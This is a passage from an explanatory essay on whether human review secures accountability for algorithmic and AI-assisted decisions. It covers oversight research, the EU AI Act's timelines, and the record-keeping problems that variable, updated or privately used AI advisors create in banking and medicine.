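A hospital's imaging software usually saves its warnings, so a patient's lawyer can find out whether the radiologist overrode one. But a physician who asks a chatbot on a personal phone may leave no record at the hospital. Fear of liability could therefore lead some physicians to follow official tools too readily and to consult unofficial ones in private.

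### Does human review secure accountability?

All these rules assume that a person who reviews the software's output can correct it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared 41 policies that called for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt.

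Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed that the system had told a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had misread a situation that the plant's design made very hard to understand.

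The flight experiments and the trials with planted errors support much of Green's argument, but reviewers do sometimes catch a system's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the software show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family to check the score against, as Costello's suppliers had about customers they knew.

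Human review can be worthwhile even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. Someone refused credit by a bank may want to explain a missed payment to a person who can change the decision. European law protects this opportunity to be heard, but applicants only appear to get it if the reviewer cannot depart from the score.

The objection to Elish is that operators sometimes deserve the blame. The lawyers in *Mata* had the time and skill to look up six cases and could have withdrawn the brief, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island lacked reliable information about the valve. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) give four conditions that help tell such cases apart. An effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. When an employer denies its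 staff that power and access, it is fairer to blame the employer.

Workload alone can make proper review impossible. Suppose a bank has an officer sign 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 12 minutes. The officer has only 2.4 minutes for each recommendation, and could properly check just 40 a day. If the bank instead had the officer check 40 chosen at random and stopped requiring signatures on the rest, it would have 800 proper checks after 20 working days. If 5 percent of the recommendations were wrong, the bank could estimate the error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Most individual mistakes would still get through, and the bank would have to take responsibility for the unchecked decisions instead of assigning it to the officer.

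The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness is a weak remedy, since explaining the two kinds of error to Skitka's students did not reduce their errors of omission. The requirement for training and authority is more useful because a court or supervisor can check whether the organization met it, as well as examining the reviewer's behavior.

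These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 gave stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 to comply. National Law Review notes that these include credit assessment systems, which were originally due to comply from August 2, 2026. The trade association Leaseurope gives a date of August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, which can include medical devices. The privacy rules behind the two credit rulings already apply.

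### Variable answers, new versions and unrecorded use

A credit score is a fixed formula that a lender knows it is using, and most duties in lending and banking assume this kind of tool. An AI advisor can differ from it in three ways.

| What happens | Duty that becomes harder to meet | What the organization could keep or do |
|---|---|---|
| The same question gets different answers | Explaining what would have changed the result | Every answer the officer received, including rejected ones |
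| The supplier changes the model | Validating the tool and monitoring it | The version behind each answer; a fixed set of past cases to rerun |
| Staff consult a model privately | Giving accurate reasons; listing the models in use | An approved tool that saves conversations automatically |

A new version of an advisor can be more accurate overall and still make new mistakes. Suppose a bank tests its advisor on 500 past applications, and the old version gets 460 right. The new version gets 470 right, but it gets 25 of the original 460 wrong. Officers who had learned where the old version made mistakes would not expect these 25. The bank would miss them if it compared only the totals, so it should check which answers changed. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the bank also can't rerun it to explain an earlier refusal and will have to rely on the answers it saved.

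Unrecorded use is harder to handle because the organization may not know there is anything to explain. Suppose a model warns an officer about an applicant's lawsuit, and the officer refuses the loan because of it but writes "insufficient income" in the notice. The bank has then given a false reason without knowing it. Officers might leave out the model without meaning to hide it, as most of the analysts in the farm study did.

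American lenders must generally keep the written information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months, which arguably includes a saved conversation with a language model. In Europe, an organization that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as assessing a person's credit, can take on the legal duties of the system's provider once those duties apply. A bank could therefore take on a developer's responsibilities if its loan officers routinely used a language model to assess credit, even if no manager had approved the practice.

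Saved conversations can also help the other side in a lawsuit. They may show that an officer ignored a good warning or tried several wordings until the model approved a friend's loan. A bank's lawyers might therefore prefer to keep as little as possible. Courts and supervisors could remove that incentive by treating a bank with no record of how an officer used the model more harshly than one whose records show an honest mistake.
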